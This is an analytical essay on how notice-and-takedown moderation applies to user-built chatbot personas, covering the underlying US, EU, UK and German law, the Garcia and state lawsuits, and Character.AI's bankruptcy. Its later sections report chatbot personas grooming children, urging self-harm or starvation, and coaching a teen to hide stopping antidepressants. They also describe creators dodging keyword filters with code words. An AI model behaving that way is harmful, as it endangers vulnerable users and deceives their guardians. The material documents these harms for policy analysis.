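# Notice and takedown for user-built chatbot personas: how well it works and which proactive duties could replace it

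## What a user-built persona is, and how notice and takedown works

Chatbot platforms such as Character.AI, JanitorAI and Chai let any user create a persona, which is a chatbot character with a name, a picture, a greeting and instructions. Strangers can then talk to the persona, and the platform's own language model generates its replies. Platforms have largely policed personas through notice and takedown, the system websites use for uploaded songs and videos, in which a host acts on content only after someone reports it. The best-known legal version of that system is in a copyright statute that Congress passed in 1998 and meant for stored files. A persona is only partly a stored file. The rest is conversation generated as people use it, which is much harder to police through takedown.

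*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) covers 16 of the most visited platforms. Character.AI and JanitorAI each drew more than 100 million visits a month, and Botify AI, the least visited of the 16, drew about half a million.

### Inside one persona

"Psychologist" is among the most heavily used personas on Character.AI. Sam Zaia, a psychology student from New Zealand who goes by Blazeman98 on the site, created it. Tidy reported in *Young people turning to AI therapist bots* (2024) that Zaia made it for himself when his friends were busy and human therapy cost too much. He shaped its answers on depression and anxiety by talking to it and applying principles from his degree. He said he never meant other people to use it as a tool, but by January 2024 it had received 78 million messages.

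A visitor to the persona sees a name, a picture and a greeting, such as "Hello, I'm a Psychologist. What brings you here today?" The creator's form has room for far more. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) describes four text fields besides the name: a short description that works as a subtitle, the greeting, a long description of up to 500 characters, and a definition of up to 32,000 characters, or about five thousand words, which the creator can use however they like. According to *Character Book*, Character.AI's undated guide for creators, the quick version of the form takes less than a minute. The creator can make the persona public, so that everyone can find it, or keep it private. According to Techopedia, there is also an unlisted setting, which produces a link that the creator can share with other members.

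The stored text and picture together make up the persona card, and outsiders usually see only part of it. Wei and colleagues note that some profiles display the full definition, but most personas and platforms do not. JanitorAI's *The Basics*, a field-by-field guide for creators, explains that the "bio" visitors read never reaches the model. Creators put the model's instructions in a separate "personality" box and can describe the setting in an optional "scenario" field. Someone deciding whether to report a JanitorAI persona, or a moderator who checks only the public page, may therefore not see the instructions the model uses.

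Character.AI's software shows what happens to the card next. PyPI's *Prompt Poet* page documents a 2024 version of a library that joins the card and the conversation into one long text for the model to continue. In the page's example, a user named Jeff is talking to a persona named Alice. The text opens with the date, then Alice's title and description. Her definition follows line by line, as though a narrator were speaking it. Next come Jeff's description of himself, a pinned message, and the conversation so far in order. The text ends with Alice's name and a colon, and whatever the model writes after that is Alice's reply. The software assembles the text again for the next turn.

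Two details of that assembly matter for anyone who wants to control a persona. First, when a conversation grows too long for the model's input, the software in the library's basic template drops old messages and keeps the opening instructions. Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, an undated guide for outside developers who submit models to Chai, describes a similar rule, under which the persona's core text always stays in the input, up to half of the available space, while the creator's sample dialogue is dropped as the chat lengthens. A creator's instructions therefore still affect the model late in a long chat. Second, the platform can add its own instructions to the same text. The basic template begins by describing the chatbot as "meant to be helpful and never harmful to humans", whatever persona follows.

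Many personas share the same model. According to Chai's guide for developers, a single submitted model will drive millions of personas, out of about 5 million that users had made. Deleting one card removes one set of instructions but leaves the model unchanged. If the model produces dangerous advice when following one card's instructions, it will probably do so for the next card with similar wording.

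Finally, nobody can inspect the conversation in advance, because it has no fixed text. *Character Book* lists four influences on a reply: the persona's attributes, training from earlier conversations (users' star ratings, for example), the user's self-description, and the course of the current chat. The creator writes only the first. Theresa Plewman, a psychotherapist who tried "Psychologist" for Tidy's story, told it that she was feeling sad and got advice about depression, which she thought a human therapist would not have given so quickly. She could not have predicted this from the greeting, and a user who typed something slightly different would have received a different answer.

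Usually, nobody else sees that answer either. Character.AI told Tidy that chats are private to the user, though its staff can read them when they need to, for instance for safeguarding. Creators cannot read them, according to the company's FAQ as quoted in Stealth Optional's *Can Character AI creators see your chats?* A persona chat therefore usually has only one person who could complain about it, while a video on a video site can have thousands. On moderation, Lee and Joseph conclude that a company can easily put a warning label on an AI therapist's greeting but cannot easily control where the conversation goes afterwards.

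### How many personas there are, and what they are about

Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, put the number of personas on Character.AI at more than 10 million. The most detailed public description of them comes from Lee and Joseph, who crawled the site between July 2024 and January 2025. Their crawler started with the creators whose personas appeared on the homepage, moved on to the accounts each user followed, and opened up to five randomly chosen personas per user. It collected 3,023,955 personas and about 1.27 million user profiles. Lee and Joseph analyzed the content of the 2,135,118 greetings that were in English and longer than 50 letters.

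The typical persona in this collection had a small audience, with a median of 373 interactions and one like. About 48,000 personas, or 1.6% of the total, accounted for over 80% of all interactions. "Psychologist" ranked ninth, with 197 million. Lee and Joseph call these interactions "chats" and Tidy calls them "messages", but both probably used the same public counter, which measures volume and gives little indication of how many people were involved. A platform with limited staff could cover most of the traffic by reviewing a few tens of thousands of personas. But each of the millions of others has few visitors who could report it.

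About 25.5% of personas belonged to a known fandom, meaning the following of a particular series, game or celebrity. This estimate counted a greeting only if it contained a distinctive full name or at least two names from the same fandom. A looser count, which accepted any associated name, gave 53.8%. Copyright owners could therefore complain about many personas. Real people could also complain, on other grounds. Personas of celebrities, athletes and K-pop musicians had drawn 2.2 billion interactions. Therapy personas were one of the 15 most used themes.

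The way the crawler found personas affected all of these numbers. It could not reach private personas, or creators whom nobody in the network followed, so it probably favoured popular and active accounts, and 373 is likely too high as a median for the whole site. The cap of five personas per user had the opposite effect by underrepresenting the busiest creators, since the ten most followed had each made between 100 and 700. The study also lost nearly 194,000 pages with long greetings to a software fault. The site's audience must have changed since then, because Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat from 25 November 2025. Half of the group that Blake and colleagues studied, the platform's most engaged users on the chat service Discord, were aged 13 to 17.

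The share of personas that have a definition could be a good deal higher than the 4% Lee and Joseph report. They compare that figure with the 33% that had a long description, and conclude that creators rarely use these fields. But a crawler can collect only what a page displays, and most personas keep their definitions hidden. The 4% is safest read as an estimate of how many personas have a definition that a stranger can read.

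### The American procedure, step by step

Platforms imitate the procedure in section 512 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Copyright owners feared mass copying online, and internet companies feared having to pay for whatever their customers uploaded. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls the result a "grand bargain" in which the companies were protected from most liability in return for cooperating with copyright owners against infringing customers. This protection is called a safe harbor, a rule that shields a host from liability for users' content if the host meets set conditions.

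Some of those conditions apply before any complaint arrives. Under the statute, as printed in GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a host must name an agent to receive notices and register that agent in the Copyright Office's public directory. It must also have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers, tell users about it and reasonably carry it out. The statute requires termination "in appropriate circumstances" but does not set how many infringements make someone a repeat infringer. The host must also not make money directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

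Suppose now that a film studio finds a persona built on one of its characters. Its notice must be in writing and contain, at least in substance, six things:

1. the signature of the owner or of someone authorised to act for the owner;
2. the copyrighted work at issue, or a representative list if there are several;
3. the material to be removed, with enough information for the host to find it;
4. contact details;
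5. a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised;
6. a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner.

The perjury clause covers only the sender's authority to complain, not the claim that the persona infringes. A notice with serious gaps does not count as giving the host knowledge of infringement. But if the sender has identified the work and the material and given contact details, the host must try to get the missing information before it can ignore the notice.

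When a host receives a proper notice, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the persona or cut off access to it. The statute doesn't specify a time limit in hours or days. The host does not have to decide who is right. If it removes material in good faith, it owes nobody damages for the removal, even if the material later proves lawful. For material that users have stored, this protection applies only if the host promptly tells the user about the removal and respects any counter-notice.

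To object formally, the persona's creator sends the host a counter-notice. The creator must identify what the host removed and where it appeared, and swear under penalty of perjury that they believe in good faith that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification. They must also give their name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. This is a lot to ask of someone who published a fan persona under a nickname. The host forwards the objection to the studio and restores the persona 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the studio has gone to court by then to stop the infringement. Even a baseless complaint can therefore keep a persona offline for two weeks or more.

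Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement in a notice or counter-notice is liable for the damage it causes, including the other side's legal fees. A sender who was careless but sincere is not liable under this rule.

The host has no duty to look for infringement, because the statute expressly provides that the safe harbor does not depend on monitoring. But a host that learns of infringement, or of facts that make it apparent, must act without waiting for a notice. Otherwise, the copyright owner is responsible for finding the material and has good reason to look for it.

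Congress designed these steps for material that a host stores "at the direction of a user". A pirated song fits this description. It sits at one address, it is identical for everyone who plays it, and its owner can compare it with the original. A persona card fits fairly well, since a picture or a page of copied text can infringe on its own. The chat fits badly because the platform's model generates it on request for one reader, and an outsider has no address to put in a notice. The safe harbor's value to these companies depends largely on whether the law would treat such output as the user's material or the platform's own.

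Platforms nonetheless use notice and takedown for far more than copyright. When a large number of Harry Potter and Game of Thrones personas vanished from Character.AI in late 2024, the company promised "swift action" on reported personas that broke copyright law or its own policies. In the same statement, given to Harrison Dupré for *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They're Not Coming Back*, it said it also searched for violations itself, using lists of blocked terms. According to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 user reports worldwide about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and abuse, and 642 about self-harm between July and September 2025. These counts cover harmful material and activity in general, so personas may be only part of them. Character.AI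 and Chai told the regulator that when users reported images of these kinds, they removed the content and banned the account. Section 512 applies only to copyright, so its sworn statement, penalty for lies and timetable for restoration do not automatically cover these reports.

### The European version

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to hosting services generally since February 2024, also gives hosts immunity in exchange for action, but its procedure differs from the American one. It covers every kind of illegal content, from defamation to child abuse material, and anyone may send a notice, not just a rights holder. The notice must explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, normally include the sender's name and email address (not for child sexual abuse), and state a good-faith belief that it is accurate and complete. No statement under penalty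 of perjury is required. A notice gives the host legal knowledge only if a diligent host could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. The host must decide in a timely, diligent and objective way and tell the sender the outcome. It must also give a statement of reasons to the user whose content it restricts, even if it acted under its own terms. The Act provides for appeals, whereas American law restores material on a fixed timetable. All but the smallest online platforms must accept internal complaints for at least six months after the decision, and users can also go to a certified out-of-court body. Those platforms must also suspend, after a warning, both users who frequently post manifestly illegal content and people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices. The Act forbids member states to impose general monitoring, which would require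 hosts to watch everything their users post. A persona that is harmful but lawful falls outside the notice procedure and is subject only to the platform's terms.

### Four tests

In both the United States and Europe, a takedown system for personas has to act quickly, elicit honest notices, remove the right material, and keep that material from returning.

The time it takes to remove a persona has two parts. Discovery time runs from the persona's publication to the first valid report, and handling time runs from that report to removal. The word "expeditiously" in the American statute applies only to handling time. Where the host has no duty to look for violations, no rule limits discovery time. A studio can shorten it by searching for its characters' names. But when a persona's card looks harmless and its conversations are harmful, discovery depends on the one person in the chat, who may be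 a child, or may like the persona and not want it removed.

Notices can be dishonest. A rival creator can report a popular persona out of spite, and a company can claim rights it does not have. To discourage this, Section 512 relies on the sworn statement of authority and on damages for deliberate falsehood, while the European Act relies on suspending people who abuse the system. A button for reporting breaches of a platform's own rules may have none of these safeguards.

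The accuracy of notice and takedown depends on how often hosts over-remove, meaning they take down content that breaks neither the law nor the platform's rules. Hosts have an incentive to do this, because a host that removes content in good faith risks little, while one that refuses may lose its safe harbor. The counter-notice is supposed to correct wrongful removals, but if a complaint rests on something the model wrote in a chat, the persona's creator has never seen the evidence and cannot easily answer it. Counter-notices for songs did not have this problem.

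A removed persona can come back, because a section 512 notice identifies particular material at a particular place, and a new copy elsewhere generally requires a new notice. The law imposes no "stay-down" duty, which would require platforms to keep removed content and its copies from returning. The repeat-infringer policy applies to accounts and does not stop the text from circulating. Since a persona card is mostly text, anyone who has kept a copy can paste it into a new form under a slightly different name. During the removals of late 2024, Harrison Dupré found that most personas called "Sirius Black" had gone, but "Sirius Orion Black" still appeared to be working.

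## Who is legally responsible for what a persona says

Notice and takedown protects a host from liability for other people's content, but it doesn't protect a newspaper that prints its own false story, even if the editors withdraw it quickly. A persona platform is in both positions, because a user writes the persona card and the platform's model writes the replies.

A dispute with Disney involved both the cards and the model's replies. In 2025 Disney demanded that Character.AI remove every Disney character. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in a later lawsuit, Disney alleged that some of these chatbots were sexually exploitive and dangerous to children. Character.AI said it removed the characters. Deleting cards is simple, but the model can write sexual replies even when a card contains nothing sexual.

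### Copyright: storage at the direction of a user

Section 512's safe harbor covers copyright claims that arise "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user", and a user's persona card fits that wording. If a studio finds pages of its script in a card and sends a notice, a platform that promptly removes the card and meets the section's other conditions has a good defence.

The studio's best reply is that the platform does much more than store the card. A video site plays back the film that a user uploaded, while a persona platform feeds the card to its model at every turn and produces new text from it. But courts have read "storage" broadly. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the safe harbor covered the automatic conversion and playback of uploaded videos, because those functions gave the public access to what users had stored. Sending a card to a model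 is arguably similar automatic processing, so the safe harbor should apply when the complaint concerns the card's own words or picture. It would not cover cards that the company's staff wrote, and Kentucky alleges that both the company and its users generate personas.

Suppose a persona recites several pages of a novel during a chat. The platform could argue that the text is stored because users wanted it, since the creator chose the character, the reader asked for the passage, and the software saved the conversation in the reader's account. The phrase "by reason of" weakens this argument, because the model made the copy before the system stored it. The reader also only requested the passage, whereas YouTube converted files that users had uploaded. A court would probably refuse the safe harbor for such a reply. The platform would have a better case if the model had only repeated a passage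 that the creator had pasted into the persona's definition.

If a platform loses the safe harbor, the copyright owner must still prove that the copying was unlawful and that the platform is responsible for it. *Cox v. Sony* addressed the second issue, a company's responsibility for its customers' infringement.

### Section 230: information provided by another

Many of the most serious complaints about personas involve defamation, dangerous advice and similar harms rather than copyright. Companies' main legal protection against such claims in the United States is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.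 Section 230 does not protect companies from intellectual property claims or federal criminal law.

Section 230 also has no notice procedure. A platform can ignore repeated reports about a defamatory card and keep its protection, but under section 512 it would lose the safe harbor after ignoring one valid copyright notice. For most complaints outside copyright, American platforms have therefore run their takedown systems by choice or because they feared bad publicity.

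The card is again the easier case for the platform, since the creator wrote it. A claimant could argue that the platform helped develop the text by designing the form. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the leading case on that argument, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for California and other western states) held that Section 230 did not protect a housing site when it required users to state preferences about a housemate's sex, sexual orientation and children. Section 230 did protect the site for an open box in which users could write whatever they liked. Character.AI's free-form definition field is much closer to the open box. A platform that offered "licensed doctor" as a ready-made option would be in a weaker position. The greeting appears as the first message of the chat, but it belongs with the card because the creator wrote it word for word.

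The platform's best argument against liability for a persona's replies is that the model is only a tool. The creator supplies a personality, the user supplies messages, and the software continues the text they began. If a creator writes in the persona's definition that a named neighbour is a thief, and the persona repeats the accusation, the information arguably came from the creator.

The words "in part" are a serious obstacle to this argument, because a company that helps create information has no protection for it under Section 230. A model that composes new sentences does more than pass on existing ones. Neither Theresa Plewman nor the creator of "Psychologist" wrote the advice about depression that the persona gave her. I expect the defence to fail for replies like this one, and to be doubtful where the model closely repeats the card.

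A platform with a good Section 230 defense may still have to go through a long case before it can rely on that defense. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) said in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that online services would face lengthy and costly lawsuits as a result. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) similarly argued that early dismissal was what made the law valuable. The ruling matters for Character.AI because the company is headquartered in California.

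### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known lawsuit over a persona's replies produced no ruling on either statute. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. *Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) sets out her allegations. Sewell began using the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to personas based on *Game of Thrones* characters, with which he exchanged romantic and sexual messages, but also to others, including one presented as a licensed therapist. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with the "Daenerys Targaryen" persona.

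Garcia also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had supplied computing services and later licensed the company's model. She claimed that the app was a defective product, that the defendants were negligent and failed to warn of its dangers, and that they caused Sewell's death. Her other claims were deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and violation of a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16.

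The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was not a product. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, Character.AI argued in its motion to dismiss that courts had consistently rejected claims against media and technology companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. It also argued that a ruling for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech.

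In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed. At this stage a judge must assume the complaint's factual allegations are true, so she decided only that the claims could succeed. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' First Amendment rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" so early in the case. The defendants had compared chats with video games and social media, but she thought they had not explained why words that a language model strings together are expressive.

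Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims arising from its defects, but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and reporting mechanisms, the personas' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. A platform could therefore face a claim for lacking a working report button, no matter who wrote the harmful text. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care because the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk they could control, and this duty does not depend on anyone having complained.

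Garcia alleged that user-made personas are influenced by their creators' inputs but rely mainly on the company's programming and training data, and the judge assumed this was true. If a claimant proved it, it would be strong evidence that the company creates the replies at least in part, which bears directly on Section 230. But the order mentions neither Section 230 nor section 512, so it is not authority on how they apply.

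In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman makes the best argument for the company. He thinks strings of words are obviously speech, and that the real question is who is speaking. The defendants avoided that question by relying on users' right to receive speech. This left them free to deny being publishers in another lawsuit, such as one for defamation, but it also meant giving up some of their strongest First Amendment arguments. Goldman also rejects the distinction between an app's design and its content, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does.

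Goldman's objection is convincing for human mannerisms, since a persona's "uhm" is both a design choice and part of the text. It is less convincing for a missing report button, which a court can assess without reading any chats. He also says the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites. The ruling means the First Amendment does not bar all such requirements, but it leaves open whether they are allowed for chatbots.

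No higher court resolved these disagreements. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the ruling's First Amendment analysis cursory and explains that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports that Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026. The case ended without a verdict, and the trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts.

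### The states' lawsuits

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026. According to WKMS (2026), the state relied on its consumer protection and consumer data protection acts, among other laws, and asked the court to bar unfair or deceptive practices in the app's "creation, design, promotion, and distribution". The state is attacking the company's own conduct, so who wrote a particular card matters little under this theory. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the app is a defective and dangerous product without effective age verification, parental controls or adequate filters, and that children can get around the 2025 ban on open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate.

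The first public version of the complaint had many allegations blacked out. In October 2026 the attorney general filed an unredacted version, which Horwitz described. Kentucky alleges that in 2025 one persona insulted a user's appearance and recommended starvation, and that another encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. It alleges that at least some of these users were children. The complaint also cites a March 2025 email in which a user told Character.AI's help center that a persona had become aggressive and urged suicide.

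If the account is accurate, that email was a notice about replies, and it is unclear what a takedown should have removed. Deleting the persona would have stopped further chats with it but would not have changed the model.

These remain allegations, and Horwitz notes that it is unclear how the chats arose. Character.AI did not immediately respond to his request for comment, but it has said it prioritises its users' safety. Google said it played no role in developing the company's products. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) tried to reproduce the reported behaviour and could not. His test is weak evidence about 2025, because the company had changed its safeguards before he ran it and replies vary from chat to chat. The changes included crisis tools and, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, stronger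 monitoring of conversations. Monitoring may protect users, but it also makes it harder for a company to argue that it cannot control what its model writes.

Pennsylvania brought a narrower case in May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) reported that the state accused the company of allowing a persona to practise medicine without a licence by claiming in conversations to be a licensed doctor. The state asked a court to stop the conduct immediately. The company can say that a user wrote the false claim if it appears on the persona's card, but that defence is much weaker if the model invented the qualification during a chat.

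### Britain and Germany

In the United States, a platform wants the label "user-generated content" because it brings protection from liability, but under the UK's Online Safety Act the same label brings duties.

Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explained its position in November 2024, after Sewell Setzer's death and after users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of real people and dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. DRCF's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) reproduces Ofcom's text. Ofcom wrote that a service that lets users create chatbots and make them available to others is a "user-to-user service", the Act's term for sites where users can encounter one another's content. It also wrote that any text, images or videos these chatbots create are user-generated content, so its reading covers a chatbot's replies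 as well as its card.

Ofcom's letter states the regulator's view, and a court could disagree. The letter describes user-generated content as material that a user generates, uploads or shares and that other users can encounter. In a private chat, only one person sees the chatbot's reply. Ofcom's reading therefore seems to require treating the persona's creator as the user who generated the reply, even though the model produced the words and the creator never saw them.

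In Ofcom's view, a platform must assess the risk that users will encounter harmful content and take proportionate measures to reduce that risk, rather than wait for reports. It must also give users an easy way to report illegal material. The letter set a deadline of mid-March 2025 for the first assessment of illegal harms. As well as swift takedown, the measures in Ofcom's draft codes include adequately resourced moderation and, for the most harmful content, highly effective age checks.

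A German court has ruled on a different kind of AI-written text, the AI Overviews that appear above Google's search results. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that the Regional Court of Munich had issued a temporary injunction against Google over summaries that falsely connected two publishers to scams. None of the linked sources made those connections. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content and that Google was directly liable for them.

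The same reasoning could apply to a persona's replies, which also contain statements that no user wrote. But a persona has a creator who tells the model whom to imitate and how to behave, and AI Overviews have no such creator. The Digital Services Act protects hosts that store information "provided by a recipient of the service", so a platform could argue that the creator provided the substance of a reply, particularly if the reply follows the character card closely.

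### When the host fails or is sold

All of these rules depend on a company being there to receive the complaint. On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put its losses at $8 million to $9 million a month. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell or license all or most of its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows.

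State attorneys general intervened almost at once in Character.AI's bankruptcy. In October, 40 of them filed a notice raising concerns that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*). In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the planned sale of users' chats. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, reported more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, and warned that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data. According to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, the data for sale included risk scores the company had assigned to flagged users.

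On 2 December Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform. Its bid was worth more than $32 million. The News International reported that $24.7 million of that was cash. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Disney won a separate $20 million bid for assets including a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Existing users would keep their accounts, personas and chat histories, but the accounts and associated data of users under 18 would not go to the buyer. Neither deal is final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both deals around 31 December.

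Until the sale, Character Technologies runs the service and must answer notices. The buyer would then become the host. To claim section 512's protection, it would have to register its own agent and carry out its own repeat-infringer policy. Section 512 has no rule for notices the seller left unanswered, so a cautious copyright owner would send them again. A "free and clear" order may protect the buyer from claims over the seller's past conduct, but it would probably not excuse the buyer for continuing to host an infringing card.

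Complaints about replies could be harder to transfer. If a child reported a persona before the sale, the persona might move to the buyer without the chat that proved the complaint. In its announcement, the company also did not say what would happen to personas that minors created and adults still use. The buyer could keep the old reports and moderation records, with children's details removed, but regulators could be sure of this only if a court or the sale contract required it.

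The states' lawsuits have a similar gap. Bankruptcy generally pauses private suits against a company, while governments can continue to enforce safety and consumer laws. But an order against Character Technologies would do little for users if the platform had already been sold to a buyer the order did not bind.

The strength of a purely reactive defence, in which a platform acts only on reports, depends on both the legal regime and the text at issue:

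| Regime | Persona card | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright law, section 512 | **Holds** for users' cards if the host meets the conditions; **fails** for cards the company wrote | **Probably fails**; **doubtful** if the reply repeats text from a user's card |
| Section 230, for defamation and most other claims outside copyright | **Holds**, generally even if the host ignores reports | **Probably fails** for text the model composes; **doubtful** if it closely repeats the card |
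| US product liability and consumer protection law | **Probably holds** for the user's words; **doubtful** for the platform's design choices | **Doubtful**: most claims in *Garcia* survived the motion to dismiss, but the case settled |
| UK Online Safety Act, on Ofcom's 2024 reading | **Fails** for shared personas, because the host must assess and reduce risks in advance | **Fails** for shared personas, for the same reason |
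| EU Digital Services Act | **Holds** if the host acts promptly once it knows of illegal content | **Doubtful**, especially if courts follow the Munich ruling on AI-written text |

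## Which harms a report can reach

Even where the law lets a platform wait for reports, waiting works only if someone notices the harm and wants to report it. That depends largely on where the harm appears. Anyone who searches the site can see a stolen photograph on a persona card, but only the child sees sexual messages sent to them, unless someone else looks at their phone. Some users read every harmful reply and don't want to report it, because the persona agrees with them or keeps them company.

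### Harms on the card

A persona card can be harmful in itself. It may use a real person's name and picture, copy a studio's character, or state a purpose such as coaching someone to starve. A studio, a relative or a researcher can report such a persona without talking to it, by searching for the card, copying its address and taking a dated screenshot. The moderator can open the card and read its definition, which the public page doesn't show. When the harm comes from the card itself, as with a dead child's photograph, removing the card ends most of the harm on that site.

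*Character Flaws*, a report by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, covers harmful personas that were live on five platforms at the end of January 2025: Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI. It identified more than 10,000 personas that presented as sexualised minors or offered role-play involving them. Nearly all were on Chub AI, a site for sharing persona cards, where labels marked 7,140 cards as sexualised girls and about 4,000 as underage characters in abuse scenarios. Some cards may have had both labels. Violent extremist personas were much rarer, with no more than 50 on any platform. The report also identified personas that encouraged eating disorders and self-harm, but gave no total for them.

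These counts depend on the search words, and creators know which words to avoid. Some misspelled the name of Luigi Mangione, who is accused of shooting a health insurance executive, and relied on the picture to identify him. Others used "Ed Sheeran" as code for eating disorders, or gave an adult age to a character drawn as a child. A keyword search probably misses many cards. The analysts did not chat with the sexualised-minor personas, so their figure measures what the cards advertised, not what a model would write.

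Even a visible harm can go unreported. Chub AI confirmed only 47 reports about child sexual exploitation between July and September 2025. It told eSafety that all of them came from trusted flaggers, people or organisations with recognised expertise in finding such material, so ordinary users apparently supplied none. The gap between 47 reports and the several thousand cards Graphika found suggests that most people who see these cards went looking for them. However, the two counts cover different months and use different definitions, and the 47 exclude any reports that Chub AI rejected. The platform could have run Graphika's searches itself, but it had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation at the time.

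Taking a card off Chub AI may also achieve less than it would elsewhere. Users can download many of these cards and run them on their own computers, and some were advertised as working with OpenAI's GPT-4 or other companies' models. A report to the site hosting the card does not automatically reach the company running the model.

A persona's card can also look better than its chats. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes personas whose short bios promised "suicide prevention" and "mental health support" but whose chats romanticised suicide. One persona discouraged its tester from contacting a hotline. A moderator who checked only those cards could easily have dismissed an accurate complaint.

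### Harms in the conversation

The most detailed public test of what personas write to children comes from two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15 on Character.AI accounts registered to minors. They picked ten personas to suit each child's interests, all with at least 5,000 earlier interactions, and told each persona the child's age within the first five minutes. After 15 minutes they dropped the personas that gave only perfunctory answers and talked to the remaining 26 for another 30 to 60 minutes or more.

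In about 50 hours of chat, the researchers counted 669 harmful replies:

| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

Many of the personas had harmless names. "Art Teacher", a 34-year-old character, confessed romantic feelings to a 12-year-old. "Rey", the *Star Wars* heroine, encouraged a 13-year-old to stop taking prescribed antidepressants and explained how to hide this from her parents. Disney could have had Rey removed for copyright infringement without anyone at the platform learning about the medical advice.

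The total of 669 is not a rate for ordinary use, because the testers raised sensitive subjects in some of the chats and spent most time with the most responsive personas. The groups also want Character.AI restricted to adults, and their broad list of harms includes excessive praise and "mimicking human connection". But the worst examples would count as harmful under a narrower definition too, and the groups published the full transcripts for others to check. The test is good evidence that popular personas could write such things to a child who had stated their age, but weak evidence of how often they did. The company barred minors from open-ended chat a few months later.

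A child who wants to report a chat like these can see everything the persona wrote, but has trouble proving to a moderator that it was harmful. A flirtatious reply looks like ordinary romance unless the moderator reads the earlier message in which the user gave her age as 12. Filters can also block this evidence. When a persona called "Autism Therapist" asked a tester her age, the platform stopped her from typing "13", although she had given the same answer earlier in the chat.

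A useful report would therefore preserve the whole conversation, the age on the account, and the exact text the software assembled for the model to produce the reply. Only the platform can save that text, and it should do so as soon as the user presses the report button, before the chat grows or the creator edits the card. Repeating the conversation later is a poor substitute because the model may answer differently.

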